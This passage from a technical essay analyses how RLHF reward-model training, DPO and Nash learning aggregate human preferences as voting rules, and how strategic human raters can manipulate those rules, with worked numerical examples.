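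If every batch contains varied responses without near-copies, a rater's rankings are reasonable evidence of how strongly they prefer one response to another, and Borda uses that evidence. Majority preferences are safer to use when the batch is whatever the model happened to generate. A developer with trustworthy scores doesn't need to infer strength of preference from rankings.

### Turning an ordering into rewards

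Ranked pairs puts the five-rater responses in the order A, B, C, but the training formula needs a number for each of them. Any three decreasing numbers respect the order. With λ = 1 and responses that start out equally likely, the choice of numbers has a large effect on what the trained model writes:

| Rewards for A, B and C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
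| 1, 0.5, 0 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 10, 9, 0 | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 10, 1, 0 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Adding the same amount to all three rewards would change nothing. Doubling them has the same effect as halving λ, so on a single prompt the developer can correct a poor choice of scale by adjusting the drift penalty. The relative spacing is harder to justify. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 make the step from C to B equal to the step from B to A, although all five raters preferred B to C and only three preferred A to B. Borda scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 do have a natural spacing, but they put B first, and the spacing changes with the other responses in the batch.

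Using the same rewards on every prompt also assumes that every prompt matters equally, the same problem that Whitfill and Slocum found with comparisons.

Another option is to turn the ordering into comparisons, here "A over B", "A over C" and "B over C", and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them. Halpern and colleagues report that developers often convert rankings into comparisons this way, and that many well-known systems first take a majority vote on each pair, which amounts to Copeland's method. If every comparison of A and B favours A, widening the gap between their rewards always improves the fit, because no finite gap gives A a 100% chance of winning. The final rewards therefore depend on training choices, such as when to stop or how strongly to penalise large rewards. Fitting the five original votes on A and B alone would instead give a gap of only ln(3/2) = 0.41, which reflects the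 close 3–2 vote.

If the raters gave scores, the developer could try to keep the majority's order and take the spacing from the mean scores, which are 4.6 for A, 7.2 for B and 3.2 for C. The rewards closest to these means, by squared distance, that don't put B above A or C above B are 5.9 for both A and B and 3.2 for C. The tie erases the majority's preference for A over B. To put A ahead, the developer has to choose the size of the gap without any basis in the rankings or the mean scores.

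## What reward-model training does to the aggregate

Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model to the raters' comparisons and train on the resulting rewards. They rarely choose a voting rule, but the fit is itself an aggregation rule, and under simple conditions it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count.

### Why the Bradley–Terry fit gives the Borda order

Suppose the developer has equally many comparisons for every pair of responses to a prompt, and the reward model can give each response any reward at all. Write P(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) for the logistic function. Fitting means choosing the rewards that minimise the loss

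L(r) = −Σ P(y, z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

The sum includes each pair in both directions, once with P(y, z) and once with P(z, y) = 1 − P(y, z).

To find the minimum, take the derivative with respect to one reward, r(y). Since the derivative of ln σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), the pair of y and z contributes

−P(y, z) · (1 − σ) + (1 − P(y, z)) · σ = σ − P(y, z)

where σ is short for σ(r(y) − r(z)), the model's predicted share for y. At the minimum these differences add up to zero, so for every response y

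Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z))

where both sums run over y's opponents z. The left side is y's Borda score times the number of opponents. The fit therefore gives each response the right total of predicted wins, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

Adding ½ to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, makes the right side f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the totals back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

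In the five-rater example, the Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. Fitting the model to the 15 comparisons gives B a reward of 0.31, A a reward of 0 and C a reward of −1.24. The predictions look like this:

| Pair | Share of raters | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each response's total win rate. For example, A's win rates against B and C are 60% + 60% in the data and 42% + 78% in the model. But the model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although three of the five raters preferred A. B's unanimous win over C raises B's reward, and because each response has only one reward, this also raises B's predicted win rate against A.

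If all raters share one reward and differ only by random error, the majority order and the Borda order are the same. When raters want different things, the two orders can differ, and the comparisons alone can't show whether Borda's choice or the majority's has the lower regret.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If raters compare A and B twice as often as the other pairs, the two responses get equal fitted rewards. If raters compare them more often than that, A comes first. A developer can therefore change the winner by collecting extra comparisons of the two leading responses, which is a sensible use of a budget, even if no rater's preferences change.

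Direct preference optimisation trains a language model without a separate reward model. It fits the same logistic loss but replaces r(y) with λ · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), so the language model's own probabilities serve as the rewards. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that it therefore has the same aggregation problem. With enough data and an unrestricted model, the response with the highest Borda score gains the most probability relative to its starting probability.

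### Taking a majority vote on each pair first

Many developers reduce each pair's votes to a single majority label before fitting, which amounts to Copeland's method. In the proof above, P(y, z) then becomes 1 when the majority prefers y and 0 when it prefers z, so the left side of the equation counts the opponents that y beats by a majority. A now comes first, even though the loss function and the raters are the same as before.

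But when every label favours A, no finite gap is large enough, so the fit pushes A's reward up and C's down forever. (The raw votes don't cause this, because C won two votes against A and A won three against B, so no group of responses wins every comparison with the rest.)

A small penalty on large rewards solves the problem. Adding (κ/2) · Σ r(y)² to the loss adds κ · r(y) to the right side of the equation, which still rises with the reward, so the order is still Copeland's. But the size of κ determines the gaps. With the same three-to-two votes, A's reward is 1.76 higher than B's when κ = 0.1 and 3.39 higher when κ = 0.01. If A and B start out equally likely, the training formula with λ = 1 makes A about 6 times as likely as B in the first case and about 30 times as likely in the second.

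When the majorities form a cycle, as in the example with 23 raters, each response has one win and all three get the same reward. Training then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Fitting the raw votes instead would rank Z first, as Borda does.

### Does one label per pair find the majority's choice?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use this argument to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda can pass over a Condorcet winner. They observe that labels are expensive, so developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair, which makes the result all or nothing, as it would be after a majority vote. If each pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label, the fitted rewards follow the Copeland order of those labels, and a response that wins all its comparisons ranks first.

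Their proof sets the derivative to zero, but no finite rewards make it zero when one response wins every comparison. This gap is easy to close, since the winner's reward then grows without limit relative to the others, and a small penalty keeps it finite and still the highest.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorem is about the winner among the labels, which may not be the majority's choice among people. Take a large population that splits 60/40 in the same way as the five raters, and collect one label for each of the three pairs:

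| Who judges the pairs | A first | B first | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random person judges all three | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A new random person judges each one | 36% | 40% | 24% |

A is the population's Condorcet winner, but when different people judge the pairs, it comes first only if it beats both B and C, each with a separate 60% chance. B always beats C, so it needs only to beat A, which has a 40% chance. B therefore comes first slightly more often than A, 40% of the time versus 36%. When one person judges every pair, the fit recovers that person's ranking, as happens when a single contractor orders all the responses to a prompt in the InstructGPT project.

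The theorem also assumes that the reward model can treat every prompt separately. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have three responses, one in each of the styles of A, B and C, with one label per pair, and the reward model scores responses by style alone. About 600 labels favour A's style over B's, about 600 favour A's over C's, and all 1,000 favour B's over C's. The loss is then approximately a constant multiple of the loss on the five raters' raw votes, so B's style gets the highest reward. Reward models are useful because they generalise across prompts, but this pools labels from different prompts, which violates the theorem's assumption.

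So the explanation accounts for less of RLHF's success than it first appears to, and Xiao and colleagues support it with theorems but no experiments. They say the agreement with majority rule is largely a by-product of developers' budgets. For developers who can afford several raters per pair, they recommend taking the majority vote first, an approach they call Copeland RLHF.

They also question whether a language model should be trained toward a single winner. If three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, they suggest that the model should write the first 60% of the time. Their most demanding proposal extends this to any set of rankings, and in the limit the model gives each response with a probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first. For the five raters, that means 60% A and 40% B, which is random dictatorship again. The ordinary fit, used directly as a set of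 probabilities, gives 38% A, 51% B and 11% C. C gets a share even though nobody ranks it first, because two people prefer it to A.

### When the reward model can't give every response its own reward

A real reward model calculates rewards from features of the text using shared parameters, so changing one response's reward changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that, as a result, the fitted model can rank a response below one that every rater likes less, which never happens with Borda.

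They study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features. This corresponds to training only a final layer on top of a language model's fixed internal description of the text. Their proof uses six responses and two groups of raters. Rawat simulates this setup with a 60% majority that values both features equally and a 40% minority that dislikes the first feature and doesn't care about the second.

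| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| D′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| E′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 |
| F′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers F′ to F, but the fit ranks F higher because it gives feature 2 almost no weight. The majority prefers D to E, E to F, and D to F, each by 60 to 40, and the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, about 0.27 apart. D and E differ only by one unit of feature 1, so feature 1 gets a weight of about 0.27. E and F differ by one unit of each feature, but feature 1 already accounts for their whole gap of 0.27, so feature 2 gets a weight of about 0. The near-copies D′, E′ and F′ hardly change these weights. F′ has slightly less of feature 1 than F, and the extra feature 2 that makes the majority prefer it adds almost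 nothing to its reward, which is about −0.003, just below F's reward of 0.

Ge and colleagues show that the same failure occurs for some set of responses and raters under any loss in a broad class of convex functions, not just the logistic loss. Fitting majority labels instead gives the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it, but this doesn't guarantee that the reward respects unanimous preferences either. The label "F′ over F" is the same whether 51% or 100% of raters agreed, so a rule that uses only the labels can't identify the unanimous comparisons it must not reverse.

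Their repair fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could put there. It never ranks a response above one that every rater prefers to it. Linear programming can check each step quickly.

Rawat compared this repaired rule with the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The simulation drew between 5 and 2,000 comparisons for each pair of responses and repeated each setting with thirty random seeds. These are the results with 2,000 comparisons per pair:

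| | Bradley–Terry, linear reward | Repaired Copeland rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that violated unanimity | 100% | 0% |
| Runs that missed the majority's ranking | 100% | 0% |
| Utility of the top response to the worse-off group | −2 | −2 |

The ordinary fit's violation rates rose towards 100% as the number of comparisons grew, because random errors in small samples had sometimes avoided a violation by putting F′ above F. The repaired rule's violation rate for unanimity was 0%, as expected, because the rule enforces unanimity directly. The more informative result is that its violation rate for the majority's ranking also reached 0%, with 100 comparisons per pair.

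The repair changed little for the 40% who lost the vote, since both methods in the last row put D first, the response this group likes least. The violation concerns two almost identical responses at the bottom of the ranking whose rewards differ by a few thousandths, and a language model trained on either set of rewards would behave nearly the same. Halpern and colleagues also concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they defend the test as a minimum requirement that every standard voting rule passes when it can choose any order.

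The mechanism is a bigger worry than the example. A reward model can divide credit wrongly between two features that usually appear together, such as length and accuracy, and the error shows only when one appears without the other. Real reward models usually also learn their internal features, so the linear proof doesn't apply directly. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later found the same failure in richer kinds of reward model.

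### Giving near-copies less weight

Because the Bradley–Terry fit follows Borda, near-copies can change its result too. Suppose the language model writes three paraphrases of A, and raters have no preference among the four versions. B ranked above A in the original Borda count, but its narrow loss to A now counts four times while its large win over C still counts once, so A overtakes B.

Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones. It represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses and adds a small penalty on large rewards.

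The earlier proof needs little change. The weighted fit ranks responses by their average share of wins, where each opponent counts according to its weight and each response counts as tying with itself. If A, B and C each cover a third of the space, the four versions of A have to divide A's third between them:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Three copies of A, equal weights | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
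| Three copies of A, weighted | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

Weighting restores the original scores exactly, but this guarantee assumes that raters' preferences change gradually as the text changes, so that two nearly identical responses split the votes nearly evenly. The previous section's example breaks that assumption because all five raters noticed that the single copy A′ was slightly worse than A. A's weighted score is then 0.65 and B's is still 0.63, so A wins despite the correction. Raters who must choose between two paraphrases side by side may well agree on such trivial differences.

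The developer also has to decide how to measure the distance between answers. A measure based on wording may treat two answers as close when they differ only in the word "not", and they would then share a weight although they give opposite advice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of choosing a good distance measure.

### Changing the loss function

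Another approach keeps the raw comparisons and changes the loss function, which sets the penalty for mistakes. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes losses meant to imitate Copeland's method and *Kemeny's rule*, which chooses the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. In the five-rater example, Kemeny's rule chooses A, B, C, which was also the most likely order under Condorcet's assumption about errors.

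Let d be the reward of the response that a rater chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. The soft Kemeny loss is

σ(−d/τ)

where a smaller τ makes the curve steeper. The loss is near 0 when the rewards agree with the rater and near 1 when they don't. With the ordinary logistic loss, a disagreement costs about 6 when the rewards are 6 apart in the wrong direction, and about 12 when they are 12 apart. With soft Kemeny and τ = 1, it costs about 1 both times. As τ shrinks, the total approaches a simple count of contradicted judgments, and An and colleagues prove that the best rewards then give Kemeny's order, if the reward model is able to represent it.

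A bounded loss is harder to train with. When the rewards for a pair differ by 6 in the wrong order, the logistic loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.998, but soft Kemeny with τ = 1 has a gradient of only 0.0025. Soft Kemeny's gradient always moves the rewards in the right direction, but a pair that starts badly misordered may stay that way for a long time.

The soft Copeland loss is

−tanh(b · (σ(d/τ) − ½)) + (κ/2) · d²

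The first term flattens out on both sides, at a rate controlled by b, so a confident win adds little more than a modest one. The second term stops the rewards from growing forever. An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the best rewards are higher for the response the majority prefers.

The loss probably doesn't implement Copeland's method when there are several pairs. When the loss is averaged over raters, the first term for each pair is multiplied by the majority margin, so a 90–10 majority has eight times the weight of a 55–45 one, whereas Copeland's method counts them equally. If b is large and κ is small, the total approaches the sum of the margins for pairs where the order agrees with the majority, minus the sum for pairs where it disagrees. Maximising that total is Kemeny's rule again. Both rules pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, so a test would have to use cycles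 to distinguish them.

The experiments used simulated preferences among five, seven or nine alternatives, with one free reward for each alternative and no language model. There were four sets of runs, one each for preferences that were consistent, nearly tied, cyclic, and consistent with sharp differences. An and colleagues report that the logistic loss failed to find the Copeland winner in the cyclic and nearly tied cases. Soft Copeland found it when the majorities were stable but was erratic near ties. Soft Kemeny produced an order much closer to the true Kemeny order than the logistic loss did.

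They then mixed groups with different utilities to represent a population that disagrees. The logistic loss often missed the Condorcet winner across these mixtures, while soft Kemeny always chose it. This agrees with the Borda theorem. It's harder to explain why the logistic loss's ranking was also far from Kemeny's when preferences were consistent. If one set of utilities generates all the votes, the Borda and majority orders are identical, so with enough data a fully trained fit should match both. Some of the reported gap may therefore come from sampling or from how they trained the rewards.

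A developer who already has several votes per pair can favour the Condorcet winner more simply by training on majority labels, which keep the logistic loss that existing software uses. The new losses have a clearer advantage when there is one vote per pair and many similar prompts, because training can combine the votes across similar prompts without anyone grouping them first.

### Training on the margins directly

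All these methods compress the raters' judgments into one number per response, so none of them can represent a cycle. *Nash learning from human feedback* keeps the pairwise information. Instead of a reward model, the developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of raters prefer each. The language model then trains against earlier versions of itself, becoming more likely to write responses that the preference model predicts raters will prefer to theirs. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the training target is the maximal lottery.

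A simple version of this self-play shows how it reaches a different answer from the Bradley–Terry fit. The model starts with A, B and C equally likely. At each step, the algorithm calculates each response's average majority margin against the model's current mixture, multiplies the response's probability by the exponential of that margin, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Steps | A | B | C |
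|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 40% | 47% | 13% |
| 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |

B gains most at first because it does very well against C, which is also why it wins under Borda. But training also makes C rare. Once C's probability falls below 20%, B's wins over C no longer make up for B's losses to A, and A starts to catch up. The Bradley–Terry fit doesn't adjust for C becoming rare, because it still includes comparisons with C long after the language model has stopped writing it.

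A developer who stopped after two steps would still have a model that favours B. A penalty for drifting has a similar effect if it is strong enough to keep C common. In a cycle, this simple update keeps the probabilities circling, and only their average over many steps approaches the lottery, so practical methods need an extra mechanism to stabilise training.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that, in controlled experiments, Nash learning followed the majority more reliably than standard RLHF, handled cyclic preferences better, and was less affected by irrelevant alternatives. Maximal lotteries have these properties by construction, so the experiments are mainly evidence that training can approximate a maximal lottery. They don't show that people are happier with the resulting answers.

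The preference model is also a trained network with shared parameters, and it has to predict preferences between responses that no rater has compared. If it learns the wrong majority preference for a pair of responses, self-play will train the language model towards the wrong one.

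## How strategic raters change the result

The methods so far allow for raters' mistakes but assume they answer sincerely. A rater who cares what the model learns may do better by answering insincerely. *Strategic rating* means misreporting one's judgment to move the result towards what one prefers. An aggregation rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain this way, whatever the others report.

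### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

With two responses, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the response you like less can only help that response. With three or more, nearly every rule sometimes rewards misreporting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s for rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule picks exactly one winner from the raters' rankings, without using chance.
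- Raters may submit any ranking.
- At least three responses can win, each under some set of rankings.

The only strategyproof rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, which always follow one particular rater. Raters can therefore sometimes gain by misreporting under Borda, minimax and ranked pairs, with any fixed way of breaking ties. Switching to scores doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard's original result also covers ballots that aren't rankings.

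Adding chance to the rule helps only a little, because a strategyproof rule that uses rankings and chance has to be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed responses. The simplest example is random dictatorship, which draws one rater's ballot at random and selects the response that rater ranked first. A rater gains nothing by misreporting their favourite, since their ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and then their first choice wins.

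The median is a useful exception once the second condition is dropped. It is strategyproof if each rater only wants a response's final score to be close to their honest score. A rater who thinks the median is too high has already scored below it, and an even lower score doesn't move it. But a rater who wants one response to beat another can still gain by misreporting.

The theorem does not establish how many people it takes to change a result or how much harm they do. Both depend heavily on the aggregation rule.

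### Exaggeration and burying in a close contest

Raters have two main tactics. *Exaggeration* means giving more extreme scores than one believes, such as 0 for a rival that deserves an 8. *Burying* means ranking a strong rival last, below responses that one likes even less. Suppose that 100 raters judge three responses, with these honest rankings and scores:

| Number of raters | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
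|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | A, B, C | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 44 | B, A, C | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Total score | | 827 | 823 | 100 |

A beats B by 51 votes to 49 and beats C by 90 to 10, so it is the Condorcet winner. It also leads B by 141 points to 139 under Borda and by 827 to 823 in total score. A and B both have a median score of 8, but majority judgment's tie-break favours A. Suppose some of the 44 raters who rank B first, A second and C third try to make B win outright.

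Under the mean, one strategic rater can change the winner. Lowering A's score from 8 to 0 cuts A's total to 819, and B wins with 823. Range normalisation doesn't prevent this, because the rater already uses both ends of the scale.

Under Borda, three strategic raters are enough to make B win. Each rater who reports B, C, A instead of B, A, C moves one point from A to C. Two such raters produce a tie at 139, and with three, B wins by 139 to 138. The same tactic works on ordinary reward-model training, because the Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda order when raters compare every pair equally often. If all 100 raters judge all three pairs, three false answers out of 300 are enough to put B's reward above A's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the incentive to misreport as a reason to treat feedback collection as a design problem in its own right.

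Minimax is much harder to manipulate. B loses only to A, by two votes, and B's supporters can't change that because they already rank B above A. To make B win, they have to make A lose to C by more than two votes. If 42 of them rank A below C, C beats A by four votes, 52 to 48, and minimax picks B. Ranked pairs then also picks B, because it accepts B over C and C over A before it reaches A over B.

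| Rule | B supporters who must misreport |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, five scores off each end | 1 |
| Borda | 3 |
| Majority judgment | 36 |
| STAR | 41 |
| Minimax or ranked pairs | 42 |
| Copeland | No number is enough |

Trimming doesn't help here because C's supporters gave A honest scores of 1 and 2, which make up most of the scores that the rule drops. Under STAR, lowering A's score doesn't help B unless it keeps A out of the runoff, because A beats B there by 51 to 49. B's supporters have to get C into the runoff instead of A, which takes 41 people giving A 0 and C 10. Under Copeland, the best they can achieve is a three-way tie.

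Under maximal lotteries, B's supporters cannot gain by misreporting in this example. If all 44 bury A, the lottery picks A with probability 89%, B with 9% and C with 2%. B's supporters gain two points when B replaces A but lose eight when C does, so on average they break even. More elaborate misreports can make B more likely, but C's probability is always at least a quarter of B's, so they never do better than break even. If they had valued A at 5 instead of 8, burying A would benefit them.

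### How far the counts depend on the numbers

One rater can change which option has the higher mean only because A's average of 8.27 is so close to B's 8.23. If A led by half a point on average, or 50 points in total, it would take seven raters who each lowered A from 8 to 0 to put B ahead.

Under Borda, a strategic rater's influence also depends on the number of responses. With three responses, a rater who moves A from second place to last takes one point from it. With nine, the same move takes seven points, so a single rater could overturn a lead of six. A developer who adds poor responses to a batch therefore lets raters take more points from a rival response by ranking it below them.

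The figure of 42 for minimax depends mostly on C being weak. If the four groups contained 28, 26, 23 and 23 raters instead of 46, 44, 5 and 5, A would still beat B by 51 to 49, but its win over C would shrink to 54 to 46. Six raters could then make B win under minimax or ranked pairs, while Borda would still need three. Majority methods are therefore hard to manipulate in this way when the third response is bad, but much easier to manipulate when all three are close.

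A successful misreport may do little harm. If B wins the original contest, the regret is only 0.04 points. More generally, suppose m of n raters on a 0–10 scale exaggerate in favour of a response they truly prefer to the honest winner. Each can widen that response's lead over the honest winner by at most 10 points, so it can win only if its honest mean was within 10m/n of the best. That limit is 0.1 points if one rater in 100 exaggerates and 2 points if 20 do, which is enough to matter.

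### When both sides misreport

A's supporters can use the same tactics. If all 90 supporters of A and B give the other group's favorite 0, the totals are 475 for A, 455 for B and 100 for C, so A wins again. The scores no longer show that most people would have been nearly as happy with B, but losing that information does no harm in this case.

The result is far worse with rankings. If all 90 bury their rival, C gets 110 Borda points, A gets 97 and B gets 93. C wins with a regret of 7.27, even though 90 of the 100 raters like it least. Changing to a majority method doesn't help, because C also beats A by 54 to 46 and B by 56 to 44 in the reported rankings.

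The difference arises because a rater who lowers A in a ranking has to raise something else. With scores, a rater can lower A and leave C at 0. The mean is the easiest of these rules to manipulate, but a response that almost everyone dislikes doesn't win when both camps exaggerate their scores. A rater who ranks responses and realizes that C might win has a reason not to lower A. That deterrent depends on the rater having some idea of what others will do, and a person who rates responses alone on a website usually has none.

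### The cost of ruling out manipulation

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to steer the trained model. A rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, such as how detailed or warm it is, and the rater's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater picks a false set of weights and answers all comparisons as a person with those weights would. The developer wants to maximize the average reward over all raters.

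One of their examples has two raters and two responses:

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 1, who values only feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, who values only feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1 pretends to dislike feature 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reported total | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When raters answer honestly, a method that maximises total reward picks response a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike feature 2, which they don't care about, the method picks b instead and rater 1 gains 0.25. Methods that protect the worst-off rater can be manipulated too, because a rater can pretend to be worse off than they are.

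They also show that one strategic rater can destroy almost all the average reward, in an example where some raters have much more at stake than others. In a version with scores, nine raters honestly score one response at 1 and the other at 0. The tenth gains almost nothing from either but gives the second response a 10, so the second response wins by 10 points to 9. The average reward falls from 0.9 to nearly zero. Range normalisation would prevent this version by giving each of the nine as much weight as the tenth.

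A strategyproof method avoids this problem but can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. They derive this limit from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries. The worst case arises when each rater's favourite response is worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to anyone else, while another response is worth almost 1 to everyone. A method that follows one rater's preferences, even a rater chosen at random, never picks this shared second choice. With 100 raters, the average reward is then about 0.01 instead of nearly 1.

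Most contests aren't like that. In the 100-rater example, random dictatorship picks A 46% of the time, B 44% and C 10%, for an average utility of 7.53, or 91% of the best. Its regret of 0.74 is still far greater than the 0.04 that one successful exaggerator causes under the mean. Random dictatorship fully protects against lying, but in this contest it would be worth using only if the developer feared something like mass burying.

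### Taking the median of raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate.) It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out which other weights are also plausible for that rater, given the amount of data.
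3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Doing this for every plausible combination gives a set of possible medians.
4. Choose the policy that has the highest reward under the least favourable of these medians.

The method relies on the assumption that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median weight matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A rater who likes warmth already counts as a vote for more of it, and can't add to that vote by exaggerating how much they like it.

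With a limited number of comparisons, estimation errors can give a weight the wrong sign, and a rater may gain a little by exaggerating to prevent this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. The guarantee also requires comparisons that cover every kind of policy that a misreport could produce, whereas ordinary guarantees require good data only about the best policy.

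The bound on the method's regret has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k·√(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors and the coverage of the data. Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters, and n the number of comparisons per rater. The second part grows with the number of raters. Ignoring constants, it is 40 × 0.1 = 4 for 40 raters with 1,000 comparisons each and ten features, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 1.6 million comparisons per rater. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual regret may be much lower.

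The first part of the bound is more doubtful, because it relies on the median weight approaching the mean weight as the number of raters grows. This is reasonable if tastes are spread symmetrically. But if 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4, the median is −1 and the mean is +1, however many raters there are. The method would then minimise a feature that raises average reward, which is the same conflict between majority and mean as in the five-rater example.

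The method also makes the strong assumption that features are independent. A language model can't always make an answer more complete without making it longer, and three fixed responses offer only three combinations of features. The case for the method is theoretical, and its proofs don't show how real raters would behave.

A later theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), suggests that ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable to strategic raters when their choices involve no randomness. Such raters can lie about which response they prefer, but not about how strongly they prefer it. In the setting the paper studies, RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote, and the remaining difference shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. This doesn't protect the ranking of three responses to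 one prompt, because that ranking doesn't split into separate issues. Under Borda, three raters who also gave definite answers were enough to bury A.

### Limiting each rater's influence

A developer can also accept that some raters will misreport and limit how far any of them can move the result. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) study this for systems where each person scores only a few of the many items. They require that removing any one person's scores changes no item's final score by more than a chosen amount L. Ten malicious raters can then move a score by at most 10L.

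Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement. If only one person has scored a response, that person decides its mean and its median. Allouah and colleagues instead choose the final score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − xᵢ|

where the xᵢ are the raters' scores. The sum on its own would give the median. The first term works like a spring that pulls z towards 0, while each rater pulls with the same fixed force towards their own score. With L = 0.1, one rater can move the score from 0 to 0.1 at most, and ten can move it to 1. It takes 50 raters who all give a 5 to bring the final score to 5.

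That would be a severe restriction for preference datasets with three to five raters per response. If five raters all give a 10, the result is 10 only if L is at least 2. With L = 2, the rule gives A 2, B 6 and C 2 in the original five-rater example, although A's median is 7. Three raters pull A up and two pull it down, so the net pull of one rater lifts it only two points above 0. If the spring pulls towards the middle of the scale instead, the results are 7, 6 and 3, and A wins. With so few raters, the winner can depend on the developer's choice of default score.

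Sparse scores cause a second problem, because raters who see different items put them on different scales. Allouah and colleagues give an example in which two kinds of rater agree perfectly about four items but use different scales, and each kind sees only three of the items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First kind of rater | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
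| Second kind of rater | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First kind, range-normalised | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | |
| Second kind, range-normalised | | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 |
| After matching the shared items | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The middle gap is twice as large as the outer ones in the true values, but four times as large after averaging the normalised scores. Both kinds of rater scored items 2 and 3, and their normalised scores put the same distance between them. The second kind's scores for these items are 0.33 lower, so adding 0.33 to all of that kind's scores restores the correct spacing.

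Their algorithm, Mehestan, does this for every pair of raters who have scored items in common. It estimates how much to stretch and shift each person's scores, then combines the adjusted scores with the spring rule. A malicious rater could distort other people's scales at the matching stage, so Mehestan also limits each rater's influence there, using a mean that ignores how far a score lies outside a central range. The range widens as more people take part, until the result is an ordinary mean.

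The Mehestan experiments used 300 simulated items and 150 voters who agreed about the items but used different scales. In the tests with malicious voters, each honest voter scored about 8% of the items, leaving some of the best and worst unscored. The malicious voters scored every item, and all submitted the same set of random scores. If a tenth of the voters are malicious, they supply about 58% of all the scores, which is why a median offers so little protection.

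The main measure was the correlation between the final scores and the true values. A plain median failed with or without malicious voters. With no malicious voters, Mehestan recovered the true values once voters had scored enough items, while a median of range-normalised scores never fully did. But when voters had scored very few items, Mehestan did worse than the range-normalised median, because too few voters had scored the same items. Compared with unlimited influence, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy slightly when all voters were honest and improved it when some were malicious.

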